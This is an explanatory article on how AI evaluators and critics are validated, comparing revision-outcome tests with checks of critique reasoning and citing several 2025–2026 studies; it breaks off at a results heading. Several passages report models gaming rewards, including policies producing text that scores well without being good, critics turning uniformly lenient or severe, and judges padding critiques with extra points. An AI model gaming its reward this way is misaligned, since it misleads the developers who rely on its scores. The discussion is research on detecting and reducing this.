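# Judging AI evaluators by downstream outcomes or by the soundness of their reasoning

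## What an AI evaluator does, and two ways to check it

An AI evaluator is a model that judges what another model has produced. Developers of large language models use evaluators to rank answers and find mistakes. Their most consequential use is to supply the signal that a model learns from during training. Evaluators can be wrong too, so they need to be checked. One way is to look downstream and measure whether answers improve after another model has used the evaluator's comments or scores. Another is to read the comments and check whether their reasoning is correct. These two checks sometimes give different results. Researchers who study the quality of medical care have argued over much the same choice since the 1960s, whether to judge doctors by how their patients fare or by whether the patients received the right care.

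### How an evaluator trains a model

The evaluator used in training is usually a *reward model*, which scores or ranks another model's outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one people preferred, and fit a reward model to those preferences. Then they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher.

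In its conventional, "scalar" form, a reward model is a language model with one extra layer, which turns a prompt and a response into a single number r. Training minimises the loss

−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the preferred response scores 3 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.05. If it scores 3 points below, the loss is about 3.05. Only the gap between the scores matters, never their absolute level.

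Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train a model, called the *policy*. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over thousands of batches of prompts. Because the scores only approximate what people want, the policy can learn to produce text that scores well but isn't good. Developers therefore commonly add a penalty for moving far from a frozen copy of the original model.

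The algorithm also needs some standard for what counts as a high score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheap one, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the group's own average:

advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's mean score) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

The advantage sets how strongly training pushes the policy towards or away from an answer. Suppose four answers to one problem score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. Proximal policy optimisation, an older method, takes its baseline from an additional model, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, so it doesn't need that model. If an evaluator adds the same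 amount to every score in a group, the advantages don't change, because the formula subtracts the mean. If it scores a wrong answer above the right one, training pushes the policy towards the wrong answer.

### Evaluators that write out their reasons

A scalar reward model outputs a single number without the reasons for it, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists among the limits of such models. A *generative reward model* first writes a *critique*, which names faults or merits in a response and gives grounds for them, and then a *verdict* on whether the response is correct or which of two responses is better. In the simplest version, also called LLM-as-a-judge, a developer prompts an ordinary language model to compare two answers, explain the comparison briefly and finish with A, B, or C for a tie. *Making Evaluation Explicit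 Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits evaluation into three decisions: which criteria matter, how the responses compare on each criterion, and how to combine those comparisons into a preference. A label for the preferred response directly supervises only the last decision.

A simple rule can score tasks that have an answer key or a set of software tests, so these tasks don't need a written evaluation. For other tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says the company no longer uses scalar reward models, which give each answer a single score. Instead, the model being trained also serves as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judgments. DeepSeek still trains its specialist models with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. Other developers seem to be moving in a similar direction.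 *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 among the systems whose training or data pipelines include rubric-like criteria, which state explicitly what a good answer should contain. Companies document these practices only in part.

A critique can also guide a rewrite. A model that writes critiques is a *critic*, whether or not it also gives scores, and a model that uses a critique to rewrite a response is a *reviser*. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) calls the reviser an actor and describes the sequence as four pieces of text: an instruction, an initial response, a critique and a revised response.

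The terms "outcome reward model" and "process reward model" can be misleading here. An outcome reward model estimates whether a solution will end in a correct answer, and a process reward model scores each step of the solution. Both grade the policy's work, whereas checking an evaluator means examining the grading itself.

### One solution, two critiques

Take a small arithmetic problem. A school has 12 boxes of 24 pencils. It gives 15 pencils to each of 16 classes, finds 12 more in a cupboard, and shares what it now has equally among 5 teachers. How many does each teacher get? A model answers:

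1. 12 × 24 = 288 pencils in the boxes.
2. 16 × 15 = 240 pencils for the classes.
3. 288 − 240 = 58 pencils left.
4. 58 + 12 = 70 pencils with those from the cupboard.
5. 70 ÷ 5 = 14 pencils for each teacher.

The error is in step 3, where the remainder should be 48. Steps 4 and 5 are calculated correctly but use the wrong remainder. The right answer is 12.

Two critics examine the solution. One finds the error in step 3 and gives the correct subtraction. The other accepts step 3 and wrongly rejects the division in step 5. Both give the verdict "incorrect". Suppose the reviser is good at arithmetic. Given the step-3 critique, it replaces 58 with 48 and carries the change through to get 12. Given the step-5 critique, it redoes the whole calculation, finds the bad subtraction, and also gets 12.

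| | Step-3 critique | Step-5 critique |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given | 288 − 240 is 48, not 58 | 70 ÷ 5 is not 14 |
| Is the reason true? | Yes | No |
| Verdict | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Answer after revision | 12 | 12 |
| Revision gain | 1 | 1 |

*Revision gain* is the score of the revised response minus the score of the original. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the gain is 1 in both columns.

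*Outcome validation* judges an evaluator by what happens to outputs after someone uses its critiques or scores. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) apply this principle in *RealCritic*, a test that counts a critique as good if the correction that follows it is right. They call the test closed-loop, a term from control theory, because the critique's effect feeds back into its grade. Earlier tests were mostly open-loop, meaning that they graded a critique without applying it, often by comparing its verdict with an answer key. Neither kind of test can distinguish the pencil critiques, since both have the same verdict and lead to the same correction.

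A slower form of outcome validation is to train a policy on the evaluator's scores and then measure the policy. This can give different results from testing the evaluator's verdicts. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) includes an experiment illustrating that the most accurate judge may not produce the best policy.

A *reasoning check* judges an evaluator by whether its reasons are true, relevant and complete. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing a model's reasons with those that human experts gave for the same judgment. On the pencil problem, the step-3 critique passes and the step-5 critique fails because its reason is false. A complaint that the solution never defines "left over" might be true but irrelevant to the wrong answer. If the solution had contained a second error, a critique that named only step 3 would be true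 and relevant but incomplete. The person or model that does this checking is called a *meta-judge*.

The false reason in the step-5 critique doesn't matter for this reviser and this problem, because the answer still comes out right. A weaker reviser might follow the critique, change a correct division and leave the subtraction alone. Training is a further concern, because a developer who rewards critics for correct verdicts rewards the step-5 critique as much as the other one. *EnGRICH* (2026) warns that training can reinforce such lucky successes. A critic can easily be right by luck when a verdict has only two possible values. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right verdicts with flawed critiques are frequent when models choose between two responses, while right answers from invalid reasoning are very rare when they solve mathematics problems.

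### Structure, process and outcome

Health care has terms for this choice. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) distinguishes three things an assessor can examine. *Structure* is the setting of care, including buildings, equipment, staff qualifications and how the institution is run. *Process* is the care itself, from taking a patient's history to performing an operation. *Outcome* is the result for the patient, such as recovery, restored function or survival. Structure is the easiest to record and the furthest from the patient. An assessor who relies on it assumes that good settings produce good care, but Donabedian noted that hospital accreditation alone did not seem to be associated with better care, at least in New York City.

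Outcomes are attractive measures of care because hardly anyone disputes the value of recovery and survival, and many outcomes can be measured fairly precisely. Donabedian nevertheless had several reservations. An outcome depends on medicine's power to treat a condition as well as on a particular doctor's skill in applying it, and an assessor may want to know only about the skill. Many things other than care also affect how a patient fares. Some results take decades to appear, long after the assessment is needed. An assessor may also choose the wrong outcome, such as survival for a disease that cripples but does not kill. Even an apparently obvious good can depend on the patient's life. Doctors considered it good medicine to fix a congenitally dislocated hip in a set position, but the result could disable a Navajo patient who spent much of the day in the saddle or sitting on the floor. Finally,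 an assessor cannot tell from a poor outcome which part of the care was at fault.

Donabedian still accepted outcomes as a measure, calling them "the ultimate validators" of the quality of care. Assessing process means checking whether the doctor gathered appropriate and complete information, had grounds for the diagnosis and treatment, and carried out procedures competently. Donabedian conceded that such judgments are less stable and less final than a count of outcomes, but thought they might be more relevant to whether medicine is properly practised. He observed that a doctor being assessed on logic may deserve a good mark even when the laboratory supplied false data.

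What Donabedian called "conditional or interim validity" reconciles the two positions. Once clinical research establishes that a treatment improves health and the treatment becomes a standard, assessors can hold doctors to it without waiting to see what happens to each patient. The standard is only as good as the research behind it. Donabedian pictured care as a chain of events, each the result of the one before and a means to the next, and he wanted evidence for each link. A conclusion becomes weaker as it skips more links.

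In 1974 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine declared, over the dissent of one member, that quality should be measured by results. McAuliffe (1979) argued in *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care* that a good result does not establish that the care was good, because the best care can fail, sometimes in most cases, and patients often recover despite poor care. Supporters of outcome measures raised a serious objection. Judging the process of care requires knowing which treatments work, and for most procedures nobody had run the experiments. McAuliffe answered that uncontrolled outcomes cannot supply that knowledge. Medicine uses randomised trials because severity of illness and other influences obscure the effect of treatment, and the same influences affect the outcomes in a hospital's records. A treatment that helps may show no correlation with recovery in those records, or even a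 negative one.

### How far the comparison goes

Much of this applies to the pencil problem, where the faulty solution corresponds to the patient, the critique to the treatment, and the revised answer to the patient's later health. The answer 12 depends on the reviser's skill as well as the critique, just as survival depends partly on how ill the patient was, which hospital statisticians try to correct for. A revision gain of 1 doesn't show that the step-5 critique pointed at the wrong line. A sound critique can also be followed by a wrong answer, for example if the reviser accepts the correction in step 3 but then adds 48 and 12 to make 50.

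The largest difference from medicine is that an experimenter can repeat the test under the same conditions, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. Kim and colleagues draw several critiques of the same initial response and have the same reviser act on each, which holds the problem, the response and the reviser's ability fixed. The experimenter could also run the reviser without a critique. McAuliffe's objection about uncontrolled outcomes is therefore much weaker here. Donabedian's objection that outcomes do not locate the fault still applies fully. A strong enough reviser could produce 12 in each of a hundred runs with the step-5 critique, even though that critique is false.

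Reasons are also easier to check in arithmetic than in medicine. Anyone can check that 288 − 240 is 48 without running a trial, but the claim that a drug helps in a given illness rests on earlier patients' outcomes. This advantage is smaller for essays or research reports, where the standard for a good critique depends on agreement among competent readers, much as Donabedian's standards of practice depended on agreement within the profession.

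Trials are easy to repeat only when the outcome is a single revision. When developers judge an evaluator by the policy it has trained, each trial requires a full training run, and the result arrives late and depends on the choice of prompts and training settings as well as the evaluator's scores. Their situation is then much closer to the hospital's.

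## Scoring a critique by the revision that follows it

Scoring a critique by its effect requires a task whose answers a program can mark. The test then has five steps.

1. The experimenter picks a question with a known answer, such as a mathematics problem or a programming task with software tests.
2. A model writes a first response, and the program marks it right or wrong.
3. The critic reads the question and the response, but not the answer key, and writes a critique.
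4. The reviser reads all three texts and writes a new response.
5. The program marks the new response.

Experimenters score a critique by the mark from step 5 or by the revision gain, which is that mark minus the one from step 2. They don't grade the critique itself. The revision gain from a single critique can only be 1, 0 or −1, so they average over hundreds of questions.

### What a correct verdict can hide

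RealCritic, the closed-loop test, was a response to open-loop tests such as CriticBench, which counts a critique as good if its verdict matches the answer key. Tang and colleagues argued that a critic can reach the right verdict without a useful analysis. To measure how often this happens, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write critiques for 100 competition problems from CriticBench and asked graduate students in technical subjects to compare each critique with a reference solution.

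| Critic's verdict | Students rated the critique high quality | Students rated it low quality | All critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the answer key | 55.3% | 26.0% | 81.3% |
| Did not match | 14.6% | 4.1% | 18.7% |
| Either | 69.9% | 30.1% | 100% |

A test that checked only the verdict would accept 81.3% of these critiques, but almost a third of the accepted ones were poor. Some of the poor ones correctly judged a solution wrong but missed the real error, like the step-5 critique of the pencil problem. Others correctly judged a solution right but claimed that one of its steps was mistaken.

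The row for wrong verdicts is less informative because, for these critiques, the students checked only whether the analysis contradicted its own verdict. A critique that approved every step of a wrong solution and then called the solution correct was consistent, so it counted as high quality. This probably explains why most critiques with wrong verdicts got a good rating.

### RealCritic's method and results

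RealCritic ignores the verdict and marks the correction:

performance = E[ 1(correction is right) ], where (critique, correction) ~ P(· | x, s, I).

Here x is the question, s is the first solution, P is the model under test, and I is the instruction to check the solution step by step, stop at the first error, explain it, and rewrite the solution from that point. The function 1(·) equals 1 if the correction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E is the average over questions.

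In one example, the problem is to find how many lawns three people can mow in two hours if two of them need 48 minutes per lawn and the third needs 24. The first solution has individual totals of 2.5, 2.5 and 5 lawns, but rounds each 2.5 down to 2, for a total of 9. The critique's objection is that people working together can combine their part-finished lawns. The corrected answer is 10.

The benchmark has eight tasks. Five are mathematics tests, ranging from school word problems to olympiad questions (GSM8K, MATH, College Math, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench). The other three are multiple-choice tests, mostly in science (ARC-Challenge, MMLU-STEM and GPQA-diamond). In *cross-critique*, the model receives one of 2,093 stored solutions by other models, about half of them right. Tang and colleagues took each wrong solution from the strongest model that failed, because its fuller working gives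 a critic more to examine, and each right solution from the weakest model that succeeded, because its working is often muddled. In *self-critique*, the model solves the question and then criticises its own solution.

Average accuracy over the eight tasks, in per cent, was as follows.

| Model | Direct answer | After self-critique | Change | After cross-critique | Change from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
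| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | −4.3 | 55.8 | +5.8 |
| Mistral-Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | −1.8 | 61.0 | +11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | −5.1 | 58.7 | +8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | −2.9 | 57.2 | +7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | −4.6 | 55.1 | +5.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | +3.3 | 65.6 | +15.6 |

Five of these six models, all from 2024, did worse after criticising their own work. Most of them repaired fewer than 5% of their solutions on a typical task and often spoiled more than 10%. The exception was o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, but its average gain came from only two tasks. Its direct answers scored just 20.1% on College Math and 68.1% on ARC-Challenge, far below every other model, and self-critique raised both scores to roughly the others' level. On the other six tasks, its score fell by an average of 2.9 points. Some of the apparent self-correction may therefore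 be recovery from unusually poor first answers.

In cross-critique, a model that left every solution alone would score 50%, so the last column is an average revision gain. All six gains are positive, but they come mainly from the easier tasks, such as GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, where gains ranged from 22.6 to 43.8 points. On GPQA-diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all six models scored below 50%, so they spoiled more correct solutions than they fixed wrong ones. When Tang and colleagues gave three of the models only wrong solutions, the models corrected about 40% overall, but fewer than 20% on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

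The formula's weakness is that the same model writes the critique and the correction. A model that is good at solving problems can write a vague or mistaken critique, follow it with the right answer, and get full credit. A model can also find the error but get no credit because it cannot finish the problem. Solving skill seems to matter a great deal. In the table, four of the six models scored higher by answering directly than by criticising and correcting someone else's solution, so they could have raised their cross-critique scores by ignoring that solution. Tang and colleagues did look for models that solved the problem afresh, but even a model that follows the format uses its own solving skill in the correction.

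Using the same separate reviser for every critic removes this advantage from comparisons between critics. The size of the gain still depends on the reviser, so some experimenters add runs with no critique or a mismatched one.

### Three ways to reward a critic

The same loop can supply a training signal. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) taught one model to answer questions and revise its answers in line with critiques, then froze it. They trained a second model as the critic, using reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on the revision. In preliminary runs on GSM8K with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, they compared three rewards: the correctness of the revision, the change in correctness (the revision gain), and a graded reward that gives most credit for correcting a wrong response and a little for keeping a right one.

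| First response → revision | Correctness of revision | Change in correctness | Graded correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rewards made critics too conservative. The critics tended to encourage the reviser to leave its answer alone, so fewer right answers became wrong, but they did not get much better at helping it fix wrong ones. The graded reward made critics too aggressive. They led the reviser to fix more wrong answers, but did not effectively reduce how many right ones it made wrong. Final accuracy was disappointing with all three rewards.

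It makes sense that the first two rewards had similar effects, since they differ only by the mark of the first response, which is fixed before the critic starts writing. Whether that response was right or wrong, both rewards are one point higher if the revision is right than if it is wrong. Subtracting the earlier mark changes the level of the reward but not which critique scores higher. The graded reward does shift the balance toward repairs, since correcting a wrong response is worth 1.0 and keeping a right one right is worth only 0.2.

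Some invented numbers show how this affects a critic that cannot tell right responses from wrong ones. Suppose half the responses are right. When the critic objects, the reviser repairs 30% of wrong responses and spoils 50% of right ones. When the critic approves, nothing changes. The average rewards are then:

| What the critic does | Correctness of revision | Graded correction |
|---|---|---|
| Always approves | 0.50 | 0.10 |
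| Always objects | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Objects only to wrong responses | 0.65 | 0.25 |

A critic that can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones does best under the first reward by approving everything, and under the graded reward by objecting to everything. Both rewards are highest for a critic that can tell them apart, but during training a critic can gain some reward by becoming more lenient or more severe without getting better at checking solutions.

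Xi and colleagues found that, during training with each of the three rewards, the critic's verdicts improved on either right or wrong responses and got worse on the other kind. They suggested that rewards based only on the revision don't account for how well the critic tells right responses from wrong ones.

### Training the verdict first

Their remedy splits training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the first response matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, and the revision plays no part. In the second, training maximises

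(1 if the revision is right) + β₁ × (1 if the verdict is right) − β₂ × (divergence from the stage-one critic).

The β terms are fixed weights. The first part rewards useful advice, and the other two stop the critic from losing the judging ability it learned in stage one. Each stage lasted 500 training steps.

With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as both critic and reviser, the results in per cent were:

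| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Verdict accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 | – |
| Fine-tuned on example critiques | 51.8 | 78.8 | 59.5 | 67.6 |
| Trained on revisions only | 53.9 | 81.4 | 65.0 | 71.4 |
| Two-stage training | 58.4 | 87.7 | 65.8 | 85.2 |

The two-stage critic raised accuracy by an average of 9.0 points over no critic. Its advantage over the critic trained on revisions only, which is the more informative comparison, was 3.9 points. On two tasks outside the training data, its average gain over no critic was 5.7 points.

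Xi and colleagues also tested the 3-billion-parameter model with parts of the method removed. On MATH, the full method reached 48.6%, compared with 47.6% without stage one, 45.9% without stage two, and 47.3% with both stages but without the stage-two terms that protect the verdict. With those terms in place, replacing the stage-two revision reward with either the change in correctness or the graded reward lowered the score by less than a point.

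Better verdicts did not always produce much better revisions. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as reviser, two-stage training raised verdict accuracy on the university-level test TheoremQA from 24.4% for the fine-tuned critic to 51.1%, but accuracy after revision rose only from 29.8% to 30.4%. With the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as reviser, the two-stage critic raised accuracy on a MATH subset by 1.2 points.

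Xi and colleagues also provide evidence on whether successful critiques have sound reasons. They sampled 600 critiques that had led to a repair and asked GPT-4o to assess them using the reference solutions. GPT-4o judged 96.2% of the verdicts correct and rated 93.3% of the critiques as high quality. About one successful critique in fifteen fell short of that rating, so cases like the step-5 critique seem to occur, but uncommonly. But the sample contained only successes, so it cannot show how many sound critiques the reviser failed to use.

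### Code and competition mathematics

Training a critic only on the results of revisions can work well in some settings. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CTRL, a method for training a critic of computer programs. The reward is 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. The critic writes a group of critiques for each program, whether faulty or correct. A fixed model makes one revision from each critique, and GRPO compares the rewards within the group. If the revisions all pass or all fail, the group provides no training signal.

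On CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.88% of problems on the first attempt. One round of critique and revision with the CTRL critic raised this to 11.76%, and five rounds raised it to 16.24%. The same critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model, improve from 20.61% to 25.45% after five rounds. But on LiveCodeBench, one round with the CTRL critic left GPT-4o at 33.39%, while one round with an untrained Qwen2.5-Coder critic brought it to 35.36%.

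Reinforcement learning helped mainly by making the critic spoil fewer correct programs. Xie and colleagues first fine-tuned the critic on example critiques, and that version spoiled correct programs on 3.03% of all problems. Only 7.88% of the programs were correct to begin with, so it spoiled more than a third of them. Reinforcement learning lowered the rate to 0.85% of all problems.

They described repeated revision as a chain with two probabilities: that a right solution stays right, and that a wrong one becomes right. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, accuracy eventually settles at 0.3 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 75%. If they are 0.7 and 0.15, it settles at 33%. A critic that often turns right solutions wrong therefore limits the accuracy that more rounds can reach.

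Xi and colleagues used CTRL to train the revisions-only critic in their comparison, and the two-stage critic beat it. Two features of the original CTRL experiment may explain why its results seem to contradict the finding that revision rewards alone are not enough. More than nine in ten programs started out wrong, so a critic could gain little by approving everything. The example critiques used for fine-tuning also drew on actual test results, which gave the critic practice in judging correctness before reinforcement learning began. A combined measure of how well it recognised passing and failing programs rose from 61.2 to 68.6 during fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with the revision reward then improved the critic's advice but raised this measure only to 69.1.

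A critic can judge solutions accurately without helping much to improve them. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found this in *RefCritic* when they fine-tuned a critic for competition mathematics. Its verdicts on solutions to AIME25, the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition, were 80.6% accurate, against 51.8% for the untrained model. Yet revision raised the accuracy of the answers only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critic often reached a correct verdict by poor reasoning, or located an error without explaining how to fix it.

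RefCritic uses two rewards. The critic earns 1 for a correct verdict on a solution. If it correctly judges a solution wrong, it also earns the fraction of eight revisions that are correct. Unlike the graded reward in Critique-RL, this scheme gives no credit when a revision happens to be correct after a wrong verdict. To save computation, Tang, Xiang and colleagues used only the verdict reward for the first 600 steps and added the revision reward for the last 300. On AIME25, the critic based on Qwen2.5-14B raised accuracy from 14.4% to 21.2%, and one based on a stronger reasoning model raised it from 49.1% to 56.3%.

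Most of the first improvement could be had without the revision reward. When the Qwen critic was trained further with only the verdict reward, for the same number of steps, accuracy reached 19.6%, so rewarding revisions added 1.6 points. It added 1.3 points on the previous year's papers and 2.1 on olympiad problems. For the reasoning-based critic, the last 300 steps raised accuracy by about a point on AIME25 and slightly lowered it on the other two tests.

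The training also seems to have improved the critics' reasoning. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, the Qwen critic's score rose from 49.7 to 68.0 and the other critic's from 68.8 to 77.1, although neither was trained on labels for individual steps.

Rewarding a critic for the revision that follows its critique may help even when it is already rewarded for correct verdicts, because a revision is harder to get right by luck than a binary verdict. For this reason, Yang, Wang and colleagues added a reward based on one revision per critique in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026). Both the model's verdicts and its own answers improved.

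### When there is no answer key

A judge can compare a revision with the original response when the task, such as a summary or a conversation, has no answer that a program can mark right or wrong. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) define a critique's utility as the probability that a judge prefers the revision to the original response. They estimate it from five revisions, with a judge model comparing each one to the original twice, once in each order. A win for the revision counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

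They compared critics trained on this measure with critics trained on a judge's direct preferences between critiques. With LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct as the base, average utility based on GPT-4's comparisons was 84.3% for the first method, 72.9% for the second, and 75.8% for the untrained critic. Human raters preferred the utility-trained critic's critiques in 38.0% of comparisons and the other critic's in 29.5%. The gap was wider for the revisions, at 47.5% to 27.0%, which shows that a critique's appeal can diverge from its effect. The raters found that the preference-trained critic often wrote thorough analyses with vague suggestions.

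This extends the method to ordinary writing, but the score is now only as reliable as the judge that compares the two responses, and that judge is itself an evaluator that needs checking.

### Rewarding the reviser

Rewards based on the four transitions can also train the model that receives the critique. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer a scientific question, receive feedback, and then keep or change their answer. The reward is +1.0 for correcting a wrong answer, +0.6 for keeping a right one, −1.0 for abandoning a right one and −0.1 for staying wrong. The penalty for staying wrong is small because a model may not know the answer. In tests, a mild penalty encouraged useful corrections, while a larger one made the model change right answers more often.

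Across three benchmarks in chemistry, biology and earth science, average accuracy after feedback rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 45.40% to 55.59% for one with 9 billion. For the larger model, Xu and colleagues also measured the gain from first answer to second as they added each part of the method. The gain was 0.11 points without training, 0.17 with a reward for the final answer alone, and 4.21 with a reward that distinguished the four transitions.

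One reason may be that the transition reward provides a training signal more often. If all the second answers in a group are right, a final-answer reward gives them the same score, and GRPO gets no signal from the group. The transition reward still gives different scores to answers that corrected a mistake and answers that were already right the first time.

Further adjustments to the reward and the training raised the gain to 6.43 points, and adding a separate model to decide the final answer raised it to 8.97. At every stage, the feedback came from fixed templates that challenged the answer, supported it or asked the model to check again. The templates contained no scientific information, so the revision gain increased because the model receiving the feedback changed, not because the critiques improved.

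## Scoring a critique by its reasons

In a reasoning check, researchers judge the critique itself, without involving a reviser. To score it, they need a way to count its reasons and something to compare them with, usually a list of reasons from experts.

### Precision and recall

Most of these scores use two measures from research on search engines. *Precision* is the share of a critique's reasons that are right. *Recall* is the share of the right reasons that the critique includes. A critique can do well on one and badly on the other. In the pencil problem, the only error is the subtraction in step 3, so four possible critiques would score as follows.

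| The critique objects to | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps 3 and 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| All five steps | 1/5 | 1 | 0.33 |

F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Recall alone would give a perfect score to a critic that objects to everything, and models do learn to do this. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that a judge rewarded for recall began to write far too many points. Precision alone does not penalize missed errors. If step 2 had also been wrong, a critique that named only step 3 would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/2.

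Early work relied mostly on people. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had labellers read critiques of summaries and mark whether each was valid and helpful. They also built tests in which the right reason was known in advance. In one, a program generated addition problems and could check a critique such as "The digit at index 6 should be 4". In another, labellers wrote summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and recorded what it was. Other labellers looking for faults found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could consult model-written critiques, a gain in recall. Precision hardly changed. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unassisted critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones.

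Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, automated the scoring of critiques. GPT-4 split each critique into the smallest statements that make sense on their own. Precision was the share of these statements that were factually correct, and recall was the share of statements in a reference critique, also written by GPT-4, that the critique covered. Human-written critiques had a precision of 83% and a recall of 61%, against 81% and 64% for GPT-3.5. People's recall may have been lower partly because they wrote less, averaging 3.3 statements per critique in a hand-checked sample, compared with 8.1 for the models. Sun and colleagues also warned that recall is a poor measure for creative tasks, since two good critics of a story may make different suggestions.

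### Rationale consistency

The most developed measure of this kind is *rationale consistency*, which Wang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team published in February 2026. It measures how many of the human experts' reasons a model recovers when it compares two responses. The procedure has four steps.

1. **Split the experts' comments into single reasons.** The comments come from HelpSteer3, a collection of paired responses with expert preferences and written explanations. GPT-5 turned each explanation into a checklist. It kept specific faults that the comments supported, merged duplicates, and dropped vague remarks and praise. The researchers kept cases with three to seven reasons, for a total of 1,000 cases in general conversation, programming, science and languages other than English. The average checklist has 4.37 reasons.
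2. **Have the model list its own reasons.** The model reads the prompt and both responses, lists its reasons in order of importance, and then gives its verdict. Every model must give the same number of reasons, such as five, so a longer list cannot raise the score.
3. **Match the two lists.** Another model compares the reasons and scores each match from 0 to 1. A full match scores 1, and a reason that only touches on the expert's point scores 0.25. A vague complaint that doesn't locate the problem scores 0. Each reason can be used in only one match.
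4. **Average the share recovered.** The total match score for each case is divided by the number of expert reasons, and the results are averaged over all cases.

In symbols:

rationale consistency = (1/N) × Σₖ (Sₖ ÷ Hₖ)

Here N is the number of cases, Hₖ is the number of expert reasons in case k, and Sₖ is the highest total any one-to-one matching of the two lists can reach.

The one-to-one rule stops a model from getting credit more than once for one broad reason. "Response A ignores the instructions" might partly match an expert's points about length, format and content, but it can count for only one of them. Because of this rule, the highest total may not include the best single match. Suppose a model's first reason matches expert reason 1 at 0.75 and expert reason 2 at 0.5, while its second reason matches only expert reason 1, at 0.5. Pairing the first reason with expert reason 1 gives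 a total of 0.75. Pairing it with expert reason 2 leaves expert reason 1 for the second reason, which raises the total, S, to 1.0. Dividing S by the two expert reasons gives the case a score of 0.5.

Because the measure is a form of recall, a false reason takes up one of the places on the list but doesn't directly lower the score.

### Two models, one verdict

In one of the paper's cases, a user wants "ads for Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress" and adds "count limit 100". Response A offers four slogans with hashtags. Response B offers three short advertisements, labels each with its style, and puts them under a heading that specifies fewer than 100 characters. The expert preferred B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, but their reasons were very different.

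| Expert's reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the product name, "Tips" | Missed | Recovered |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Missed | Recovered |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Recovered |
| Share recovered | 0/4 = 0% | 3/4 = 75% |

Both models get full marks if they are scored only on their verdicts. But o3-mini praised B for stating that its advertisements were under 100 characters, and did not check their length. It also praised B's emoji and clearly labelled options. The o3 model compared the lengths and noted that the product name was missing.

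The reasons o3-mini gives are superficial and miss what the expert cared about, so they fail a reasoning check mainly on relevance and completeness. None of them is plainly false, since B does mention the character limit and its options are easier to tell apart.

The expert's list also depends on how the expert read an unclear request. "Count limit 100" could mean words, in which case neither response breaks it. If it means characters, the first slogan in A is within the limit without its hashtags (95) but over it with them (119). "Tips" might not be a product name. A judge who read the request differently could give careful reasons and still match few of the expert's.

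Sound reasons can also fall outside the checklist. In another case, a user claims that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. GPT-5 objected that one response brought up Geoffrey Howe but overlooked Douglas Hurd, who was a minister under Thatcher. One of the human evaluators had also remarked that the man's first name was Douglas, but the model that compiled the checklist left the remark out as extraneous. GPT-5 therefore got no credit for its objection, though it still scored 100% on this case because its other points matched all three reasons on the list.

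### Results for 19 models

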